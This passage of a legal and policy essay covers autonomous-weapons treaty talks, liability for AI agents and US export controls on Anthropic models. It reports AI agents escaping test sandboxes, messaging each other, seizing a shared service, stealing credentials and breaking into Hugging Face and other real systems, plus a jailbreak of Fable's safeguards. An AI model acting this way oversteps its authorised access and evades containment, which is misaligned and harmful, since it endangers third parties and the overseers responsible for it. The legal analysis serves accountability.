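Governments disagree about how much control a commander must keep over autonomous weapons. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes more than a decade of talks on this under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons such as blinding lasers. The participants agree that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and that humans must remain responsible for using them. In 2025 most of them also accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", but they disagreed about its legal status. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross held that the law of war already implicitly requires such control. The United States considered it useful guidance for obeying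 the law, not a legal requirement in itself. India and Israel had reservations about the phrase, partly because it might require human control at every stage from design to use.

Austria and the United States disagree about what the existing rule means. Under Austria's reading, a weapon that nobody can meaningfully control is already illegal, while the United States' reading allows such a weapon as long as it hits the right targets.

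#### Reviewing weapons in advance

Article 36 requires a state to review a new weapon from the moment it starts to study, develop or buy it. The state must determine whether international law would forbid the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". It may not use a weapon that would always be unlawful. If a weapon would be unlawful only in some places, such as a drone that can't tell fighters from civilians in a crowded city, the state may use it elsewhere under conditions. Buchan (2026) therefore thinks, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, that reviews of AI weapons should also advise commanders on how to use them lawfully.

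Compliance with Article 36 of Additional Protocol I is poor. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but fewer than 20 countries were known to review their new weapons, according to a 2019 count that Buchan cites. The United States never joined. It reviews its weapons as a matter of policy, but denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which would bind it without its consent. A future administration could therefore weaken the reviews without breaking any treaty. However, the Geneva Conventions, which bind every state, require governments to "ensure respect" for the law of war, and Buchan argues that no government can do that without checking its weapons before fielding them. This duty would be narrower than Article 36, since it would not require a review during development.

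AI also makes the reviews harder to do well. Article 36 doesn't require a committee, so a single official can carry out a review, and in principle so can a commander in the field with a legal adviser. Buchan points out that the reviewer must understand how the system was trained and what its test results mean. A commander in a war zone is unlikely to have an engineer who can explain this. Even engineers can't always say why a neural network acts as it does. If they don't know why a drone picked the right targets on a test range, its success there is weak evidence that it will pick the right ones in a city where it hasn't been tested.

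A government that wants a weapon decides for itself whether the weapon is legal, and nobody outside the state checks that decision. Some governments proposed an international body to review new weapons when drafting the 1977 treaty, but the idea won little support, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*.

#### The Geneva talks

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on a treaty. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed in September on a text that defines these weapons. A review conference of the weapons convention, which ended in Geneva on November 21, was to decide what to do with the text.

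The UN arms conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), they gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an "instrument", and put off deciding whether it will be binding.

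Russia argued that the existing law of war already governs these weapons. The United States preferred voluntary norms and, according to NPR, proposed another five years of talks. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that, according to two EU diplomats, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" that need not be a binding protocol.

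On the other side, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. JURIST reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that backed a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the countries that resisted include several of those most likely to build autonomous weapons. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes Russia and the United States as wanting fewer limits on developing them.

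Changes to the draft's wording on the last night show how the majority lost. The most detailed account is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), though it is partisan because Løvold writes for a group that campaigns for a treaty. Under the draft at about two in the morning, states were still to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the prohibitions were gone and "negotiate" had become "elaborate".

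An earlier draft proposed that the new instrument should mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". A treaty on those terms would have written down much of what Austria thinks the law already requires. Russia's position is harder to defend against such a proposal. If existing law is adequate, a state should have little reason to object to writing down what it means, unless it is building these weapons and benefits from the lack of clarity.

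The ICRC's August working paper (2026) recommends that a treaty go further by banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and allowing the rest to attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks. These rules would be new, since the law of war currently lets soldiers attack enemy fighters, as well as a house or a bridge that the enemy is using for military purposes. They would be easier to apply than the present rules because a reviewer could check what a weapon is designed to attack without having to predict whether it will judge proportionality correctly in every battle. They would also forbid some attacks that would be lawful if a human carried them out, which partly explains why military powers dislike them.

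Supporters of a treaty can bypass the veto. Stop Killer Robots (2026) points to Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of member states, 65 or more, can call a negotiating conference. Bruun and colleagues note that states could also use the UN General Assembly, where decisions don't need consensus, or negotiate outside the UN, as they did for the 1997 treaty banning landmines.

A treaty made this way would bind only the states that join it. The landmine ban discouraged the use of mines, even by some non-members, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Five European members that border Russia have withdrawn since it invaded Ukraine. Autonomous drones are at least as useful in war as landmines, so a ban on them would probably come under similar pressure.

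Any treaty based on the current definition would also fail to cover much of the AI that armies use now. Buchan distinguishes weapons that decide for themselves from systems that help humans decide, for instance by identifying targets. If an officer approves each target the software suggests, the weapon is not autonomous, even if the officer approves hundreds a day and barely looks at them. That officer still has the ordinary duty to verify targets, but a treaty on autonomous weapons would not make that duty easier to enforce.

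A general rule exists for autonomous weapons, but states disagree about its most important part, how much a human must control. Authority is even weaker, because no outside body can stop a major military power from deploying a weapon it has declared lawful, and a treaty that those powers refuse to join won't create such a body. Capacity is also missing but would be the easiest to supply. More than 150 states have promised to review their new weapons but apparently don't, and they could hire lawyers and engineers to start without waiting for the treaty talks in Geneva.

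## Who answers when no person intended the harm

The law on misuse works best against a culprit with a guilty mind. A commander whose drone mistakes an ambulance for an armored car at least meant to attack something. But when OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, nobody at OpenAI had meant to attack anyone, and there was no obvious culprit with a guilty mind.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

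OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model meant only for internal research, could exploit software flaws. It had removed some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it ran the agents in a sandbox that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents got out, inferred that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution.

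OpenAI's August technical report gives the fullest account of the dates. Agents reached the internet on July 8 and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it. On July 16 it announced the attack in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), adding that it had told law enforcement but did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 a security alert led OpenAI to suspicious activity inside its own systems. On July 20 its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack, and the companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told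 the public on July 21.

Other accounts give different dates and durations, mostly because each company could see different things. Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, in a timeline that the security expert Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. That count includes two days when the agents were using other people's computers to prepare the attack, so they spent only about two and a half days inside Hugging Face. OpenAI's account starts a day earlier because its logs also recorded the agents' first contact with the internet. OpenAI first said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, whereas California's attorney general says the company learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Both are partly right, since OpenAI noticed the trouble in its own systems but needed Hugging Face's help to connect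 it to the attack.

The agents obtained credentials, copied private source code and read five customer datasets that seem related to the test. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models. Agents with that much access could have done much more damage.

OpenAI had also received warnings. In May, agents that couldn't get files they needed began leaving each other messages in a shared software service, and by May 26 they had used a flaw in that service to reach the internet. Around then, an internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access. On June 27 another alert led security staff to a run of the same test that later produced the break-in, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, after the service crashed, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the flaws it knew about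 and resumed testing on July 7, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

### Anthropic's break-ins

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations, starting in April. The prompts had told the models to break into a fictional company's computers and had said that there was no internet access. But the models did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests. One model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed within about an hour. Anthropic notified the organizations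 on July 27 and reached two of them, neither of which had noticed anything.

Anthropic at first called these incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were part of the exercise. On September 9, Anthropic revised that judgment and disclosed a fourth break-in, from January 2026. It now thinks the models were biased toward concluding that the internet was simulated, and were reckless in pursuing their task. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but carried on. When researchers reran parts of the Claude Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the environment was real, the model usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

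Anthropic uses "reckless" to describe how a model behaved. In criminal law, recklessness is a state of mind that only a person or a company can have.

### Access, authorization and intent

The broadest offense in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. Most elements of this offense are easy to prove against OpenAI. The law covers practically any computer connected to the internet, and the agents plainly obtained information. Nobody at Hugging Face authorized them, and they got in by using other people's credentials and exploiting software flaws.

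Identifying who accessed the computers is slightly harder, because software is not a "person" under the statute. A prosecutor would argue that OpenAI accessed them, using software it ran on its own machines. Courts treat ordinary programs this way, although those programs don't choose their own targets.

Intent is the main difficulty. OpenAI intended its agents to break into computers, but only those set up for the test. If someone shoots at one person and kills another, criminal law transfers the intent from the intended victim to the actual one. But the shooter had a guilty intent to begin with, whereas OpenAI had permission to attack the test machines and so had no guilty intent to transfer. Congress tightened the intent requirement for this offense in 1986, replacing "knowingly" with "intentionally" so that people who strayed into somebody else's files by mistake would not be criminals.

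Schneier asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI, and how the case differed from the Morris worm, "also an experiment that escaped the lab." In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that spread by itself across the early internet. It copied itself much faster than he expected and crashed computers at universities and military sites. Morris argued that prosecutors had to prove he intended to cause damage. In 1991 a federal appeals court disagreed, holding that the word "intentionally" in the law applied only to accessing the computers, not to causing damage. Morris received probation, community service and a fine.

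Morris wrote his program to get into other people's computers, partly by guessing their passwords. OpenAI, by contrast, had built a sandbox, though a poor one, to keep its agents away from other people's computers. Under the Morris decision, prosecutors would not need to show that OpenAI intended the damage, but they would still have to show that it intended the access.

In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), three lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr, are more optimistic about a prosecution. They point to a provision that punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that running a very capable hacking model with its safeguards off, and with even a restricted link to the internet, could count as reckless. Perhaps it could, but recklessness applies only to the damage, and the access must still be intentional.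 They also cite a case in which a court allowed a CFAA claim against Porsche over a remote software update that had unintended effects on a car. Porsche meant to send the update to that car, so the case has the same limitation as the Morris precedent.

British law would not make a prosecution much easier. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires intent to gain access, but not to any particular computer, so it would not matter that OpenAI's staff never had Hugging Face in mind. The accused must also know that the access is unauthorized. Britain also punishes people who recklessly impair a computer, with up to life in prison if they risk serious harm to human welfare or national security. This offence, too, requires them to know that their actions are unauthorized.

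### What the company knew

Prosecutors might try to use OpenAI's earlier warnings to prove the missing mental element. *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Alston & Bird, discusses willful blindness, the rule that people can't escape liability by deliberately avoiding the facts. The Supreme Court requires that the defendant believed a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. OpenAI's staff investigated alerts and repaired flaws but underestimated what they had found, which looks more like carelessness than willful blindness. The advice of June 27 would look bad to a jury, but the staff who gave it knew about misbehavior inside OpenAI's own systems, not about an attack on another company.

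Some American courts have also treated a company as knowing everything its employees knew between them, even if no single employee knew it all. This might help a prosecutor, because one OpenAI team had seen forbidden internet access in May and another had seen the June alert. Agents had also used strangers' Hugging Face credentials in May, though OpenAI's report doesn't say whether anyone noticed at the time. But courts are wary of finding criminal intent by combining what several people innocently knew. Even combined, the employees' knowledge might show only that OpenAI knew its agents tended to escape.

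Repetition could change this. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have used as a guide, treats people as knowingly causing a result if they are aware that it is practically certain. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If a company changed nothing and ran another 100,000 tests, the chance of at least one more break-in at that rate would be almost 99 percent, assuming that the runs were independent. The company would find it hard to deny knowing that another break-in would happen. That knowledge might not be enough for the federal offense, which requires intent, but it could be enough under laws that require only knowledge, such as California's.

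Agency law could make a company liable regardless of what its managers knew. Employers have to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, sometimes even when the employee disobeyed instructions. If the same rule covered AI agents, Hugging Face could recover its losses without proving that anyone at OpenAI was careless. However, the common law requires an agent to be a person and treats a program as a tool. A court could fairly naturally extend the rule to AI agents in claims for compensation. Extending it to crimes would be much more radical, since a record of the agents' reasoning could then serve as proof of the company's intent.

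### Negligence and defective products

A negligence claim requires no intent. The victim has to show that the company owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused harm. OpenAI removed safeguards, had several warnings and resumed testing two days after discovering that agents had taken over a shared service, all of which Hugging Face could cite as evidence of carelessness. OpenAI responded to California's lawsuit by saying that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That is a weak defense to negligence, because a federal appeals court held in a 1932 case about tugboats without radios that a whole industry can be careless.

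A bigger problem is that American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial harm, and Hugging Face's losses seem to have been mainly the cost of investigating and rebuilding. Patients injured because an agent disabled a hospital's computers would have a much easier case. OpenAI could also argue that Hugging Face's own security flaws contributed to the harm, which might reduce the damages. In Anthropic's case, a court would have to divide the blame between Anthropic and Irregular.

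Hugging Face could sue under the CFAA for the cost of its response, but it would have to prove a violation, which again raises the problem of intent.

Product liability fits the July incident badly because it applies to companies that sell or supply defective products, and OpenAI had not sold the research model to anyone. It would fit better if a business bought an agent and the agent damaged a hospital, though American courts disagree about when software counts as a product. In Europe, a new directive that applies to products sold after December 9, 2026 expressly includes software, but it compensates only individuals, so a company like Hugging Face could not use it.

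All of these claims also depend on a victim who wants to sue. Hugging Face's chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, and OpenAI gave the company access to a program that helps defenders use OpenAI's models. Companies that depend on each other have good reasons to settle disputes quietly, so the courts may never explain what the law requires.

### The lawsuits so far

On September 29, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law. The law covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). LASST also relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars companies from arguing in their defense that their AI caused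 the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

The new California law removes an excuse, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI knew about the access, so LASST needs OpenAI's earlier warnings to show that. The case could end before a court considers those warnings, because the computer crime law gives the right to sue to the owner or lessee of the computer or data, and LASST is neither.

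State governments have relied mainly on consumer protection law. In early August, Iowa's attorney general led 15 states in demanding an explanation from OpenAI. On August 20, Alabama subpoenaed the company under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act, seeking the names of all employees who ever raised a safety concern about any model test, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI who raised a safety concern*. Such laws let a state demand documents without first showing that anyone committed a crime. But a deception case depends on what a company told the public, so a company that openly admitted its tests were dangerous might not have deceived anybody.

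California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a broader case on November 16, alleging unfair and deceptive business practices and a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with rights that the whole community shares. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, about 700 agents took part and OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

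California can ask for penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's company and its foundation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court counted each user OpenAI misled as a separate violation. The state is also seeking any profits from the alleged violations and an order making OpenAI change its practices. The order could matter more than the money because it would bind the company before the next test.

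As of early December 2026, there appears to have been no criminal charge or settlement over the break-in, and neither lawsuit had produced a ruling on who is responsible for an agent's conduct.

### A missing test case or a missing law

People who think existing law reaches the company can argue that courts haven't had a chance to say so. In a civil case between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, a judge applied ordinary computer access law to an AI agent that shopped in customers' accounts. Alston & Bird infer that courts might focus on what the company knew and did, whether or not a human directed each step. But the ruling was preliminary and is on hold during an appeal. Perplexity also knew that Amazon objected, because Amazon had told it to stop, whereas Hugging Face never had a chance to tell OpenAI to stop.

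The optimists are probably right that existing law can handle compensation and consumer protection. Negligence law has dealt with new machines for a long time, and California doesn't have to prove a guilty mind to obtain an order against OpenAI. Criminal law has a gap, at least for a first incident. A test case could show how broadly courts will read the word "intentionally", but reading it to cover carelessness would undo a choice Congress made in 1986. Schneier is right that people would react very differently if a Chinese company's model had done this, but an American prosecutor would still have to prove the same intent.

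In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Klonick (2026) worries that lawmakers will fix the wrong problem. Klonick argues that OpenAI's account of models so capable that they broke out of containment worked partly as an advertisement. The day after OpenAI's announcement, two members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and be able to shut down their systems. Klonick thinks a kill switch addresses the problem of a machine that is too powerful, whereas the incident exposed a company that had turned off its safeguards, contained its models badly and faced no clear liability. Klonick would prefer mandatory incident reports, independent audits, security standards for internal tests and rules on who pays when outsiders are harmed.

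OpenAI's technical report, which appeared a month later, supports much of this. A kill switch would not have helped between July 8 and July 19, because nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to switch off. But Klonick's claim that "someone left the door open" is too simple. OpenAI had just blocked the flaws it knew about, and its agents found another way out within about a day of the tests resuming. The claim fits Anthropic better, since its tests did have an open connection to the internet, but Anthropic eventually concluded that its models' behavior was also at fault. Ordinary corporate carelessness is more dangerous when the system a company fails to contain can look for new ways out. This makes Klonick's proposed rules more urgent and also gives lawmakers a reason to care about how the models behave.

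### Possible repairs

Congress could close the gap in criminal law by making it an offense to recklessly run a dangerous AI system that breaks into other people's computers. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk, so someone who did not foresee the break-in would not be guilty, but someone who ignored repeated escapes might be. An offense of recklessly *releasing* such a system would not cover the Hugging Face attack, because the model that did most of the damage was never meant for release.

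The main drawback is that a company can only be reckless about risks it knows of. Anthropic found its break-ins by searching its own records, and the organizations it could reach had noticed nothing. If such a search could produce evidence for a prosecution, other companies might choose not to search. Congress would therefore need to combine the offense with a duty to monitor agents or some protection for companies that report promptly.

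Strict liability partly avoids this problem, because the company pays whether or not it was careless. Courts already apply it to unusually dangerous activities like blasting, and could perhaps extend it to tests of hacking agents without new legislation. It would give OpenAI a reason to improve its sandbox even where no one could prove negligence. But the payment would reflect only the harm that occurred, which in this case was small. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed adding punitive damages when a modest incident reveals a risk of a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for. The Hugging Face attack is a good example, though a jury would struggle to estimate the harm from a catastrophe that didn't happen.

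Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break the law, and that the law should impose duties on agents without giving them rights. An agent built this way would not have entered Hugging Face's systems, and courts could hold developers to a fairly clear standard.

Anthropic's experience shows two difficulties with a duty to build law-following agents. First, following the law depends on getting the facts right. Early in its run, Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the booby-trapped package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then decided that the internet was simulated and published it. In a later simulation of that incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Second, developers test hacking ability by asking models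 to do things that would usually be illegal, often with safeguards removed. The duty would need an exception for such tests, yet the break-ins at both companies happened during them. The duty could complement secure test environments but not replace them.

Making AI systems legal persons would help least in a case like this. Chesterman's objection that the developer could blame a system with no money applies fully here. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have argued that letting highly capable AI systems own property and make contracts would give them something to lose, and so a reason to cooperate with people. That might matter for systems that last a long time and pursue their own plans. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were temporary copies of two models trying to pass a test. They owned nothing, so Hugging Face would have had to pay for its own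 repairs even if it had won a judgment against them.

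## Whether existing powers can stop a dangerous model lawfully

A lawsuit might make OpenAI pay for the damage at Hugging Face, but it could not have stopped the agents during the intrusion. Officials need a power they can use before or during the harm. On June 12, 2026, ten days after President Trump chose voluntary testing in Executive Order 14409, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export license to let any foreigner use its two newest models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

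### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic had released the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9. They share an underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had safeguards meant to keep people from hacking with it. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organizations, so they could find flaws in software before attackers did.

Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Rasser, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the order followed within about a day. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according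 to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain what made the models dangerous.

The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it shut both models down for everyone.

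The government and Anthropic described the danger very differently. The public heard the government's case mainly from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, whose account Rozenshtein (2026) summarizes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said a trusted partner of both sides had shown that the jailbreak could yield a working cyberweapon. He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and had turned to export controls only when it refused. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

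Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, reports that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a detail missing from that first statement. But Anthropic reported that every model it tested could write the same code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap one. If so, the shutdown only deprived attackers of something they could get elsewhere. Anthropic added that the Commerce Department's own AI testers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, which is surprising because the same department had just issued an emergency order over the old ones. The government doesn't appear to have published any tests, so outsiders have to rely on the account of a company that had a great deal of money at stake.

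Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials on June 15, and the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On June 26 Lutnick let approved organizations use Mythos again. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he noted that Anthropic had "committed to work with the U.S. government on protocols and standards and releases". Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

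Anthropic also promised to give government testers expanded early access to its most capable models, along with computing power for testing and research. It is hard to call these promises voluntary, because the company couldn't sell its best product until Lutnick was satisfied. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners that the government had approved. Anthropic's experience may have influenced that decision.

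### What counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export licensing under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations. Normally BIS adds a type of item to a control list, and exporters check whether they need a license to send it to a particular country. The Biden administration added an entry for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

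Lutnick used a faster method, the "is informed" letter, in which BIS tells a single company that it now needs a license for a particular item. The letter is confidential and takes effect at once, and BIS doesn't have to publish a draft or take comments first. BIS has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Those cases are legally simple, because a chip has to leave the country before a customer in China can install it.

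With a model like Fable, it is much less clear what leaves the country. An ordinary export means sending or taking something out of the United States. A "deemed export" happens entirely inside the country. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in California, for example, the regulations treat the release as an export to that person's home country. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

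Rozenshtein distinguishes three things Commerce might have been trying to control: the model's weights, its dangerous answers, and any access to the running model.

The law applies most clearly to the weights, because they are a file that somebody could copy to a server abroad, and a foreign engineer who works with them directly has plainly received the technology. But Fable's weights stay on the servers and never reach its users, so a control on the weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein notes that such a control might lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government.

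A model's answers are a harder case. The regulations define technology as "information necessary" for developing or using a controlled item, and they already control some equipment and software for cyberattacks. A detailed answer about building such a tool could therefore count as controlled technology, and sending it to a user in Brazil would be an export. But on this theory only the dangerous answers need a license, and most chatbot requests have nothing to do with weapons. A ban on all foreign use makes sense only if Anthropic's filters couldn't separate dangerous answers from the rest, which the parties disputed. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick's letter imposed the license requirement on the models themselves and did not mention outputs.

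The government's theory is broadest and weakest on access. The Harvard essay argues that someone who types a prompt and reads the reply has not received the model. BIS wrote in 2016 that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it doesn't reveal the underlying technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service that the regulations don't cover.

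Programmers write ordinary software as source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. Showing source code to a foreigner in the United States is a deemed export, but handing over object code is not, even though a patient engineer can work out some of the source code from it. A Fable user gets less than object code, since the program stays with Anthropic.

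The government could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. The essay argues that the rule on object code defeats this reply, because the chance of laborious copying doesn't turn object code into a controlled release. That may dismiss the reply too quickly, since distillation works well enough to alarm the leading companies. Still, distillation would be a reason to limit customers who send millions of queries, and a poor reason to block a foreign user who sends only a few.

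The essay also raises the exception for software that is already public. Anthropic never published Fable's weights, but if using a model counts as receiving it, Anthropic had arguably released Fable to the whole world on June 9, three days before the letter. Commerce would then have to explain why giving people access to Fable counted as an export but did not make the software public. This argument would not apply to Mythos, which few people could ever use.

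### The provisions that Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on section 744.22 of the regulations, which restricts exports that might serve the military-intelligence agencies of certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. He used it to exclude every foreigner, including Canadian engineers working in Anthropic's offices, and did not say which military-intelligence use he had in mind.

The best defense of the controls is probably the risk of diversion. Anyone can pose online as a customer in a friendly country, so access from anywhere abroad carries some risk that a hostile agency will benefit. Lutnick referred to "diversion risks" when he loosened the controls on June 26, so this may have been the theory from the start. But a Chinese intelligence officer could pose as an American just as easily, so the theory doesn't justify treating all foreigners alike and all Americans differently.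 It would also apply to almost any capable product on the internet.

Lutnick also cited a part of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, sent him twelve questions about the order in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had gone through the interagency and public notice process that the act requires before officials identify an emerging technology and, if not, why it thought it could skip that process. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability and who would decide when access could return.

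The Harvard essay finds that sanctions law (the International Emergency Economic Powers Act) would have given the government an even weaker legal basis, partly because the act exempts informational materials.

Commerce therefore had a plausible claim to authority over the weights but a weak one over ordinary use of the models. The order stopped Americans from using them only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American. A developer that verified its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans, including those who would use the models for crime. Export law also does little about a model that American staff train and test in the United States, and the research model that helped break into Hugging Face a few weeks later had no customers.

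### No ruling and no new statute

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court. It had filed confidentially for an initial public offering weeks earlier, and negotiating probably looked faster than suing.

One of its customers did sue. Legion LegalTech, which had built its platform on Fable, filed a complaint in Washington on June 23. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export control and sanctions statutes. This was probably its strongest argument, because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 export control act from the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally lets judges strike down arbitrary agency decisions. A challenger therefore has to show that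 officials went beyond their powers altogether or violated the Constitution.

Legion dropped the case once the models were available again. One of its lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge answered that question, so the next company to receive such a letter will know little more about its rights than Anthropic did. The question could easily go unanswered again, because a shutdown of a few weeks will usually end before a court can rule. Judges can sometimes decide a dispute that is over if it is likely to recur, but only if someone keeps pursuing the case.

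On January 12, 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items (Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026)). The bill's main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting the American chips they aren't allowed to buy. When Senators McCormick and Wyden introduced the Senate version, they said that the 2018 act does not explicitly address remote access (Office of Sen. Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025)).

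The vote is awkward for Commerce because 369 representatives apparently thought the department needed to be given a power that, five months later, it claimed it already had. The vote doesn't settle whether Commerce had that power, since legislatures sometimes pass laws just to remove doubt, and the sponsors were thinking about chips. Latham & Watkins noted that the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. The advocacy group FDD Action was still urging Congress to pass it on June 25 in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and the Senate does not appear to have voted on it by early December.

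Passing the bill might not settle the question for models. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think tank's brief on the bill, argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly. A chatbot subscription is not obviously infrastructure, so the Senate's text could close the gap for rented chips but leave the same uncertainty about the next model like Fable.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

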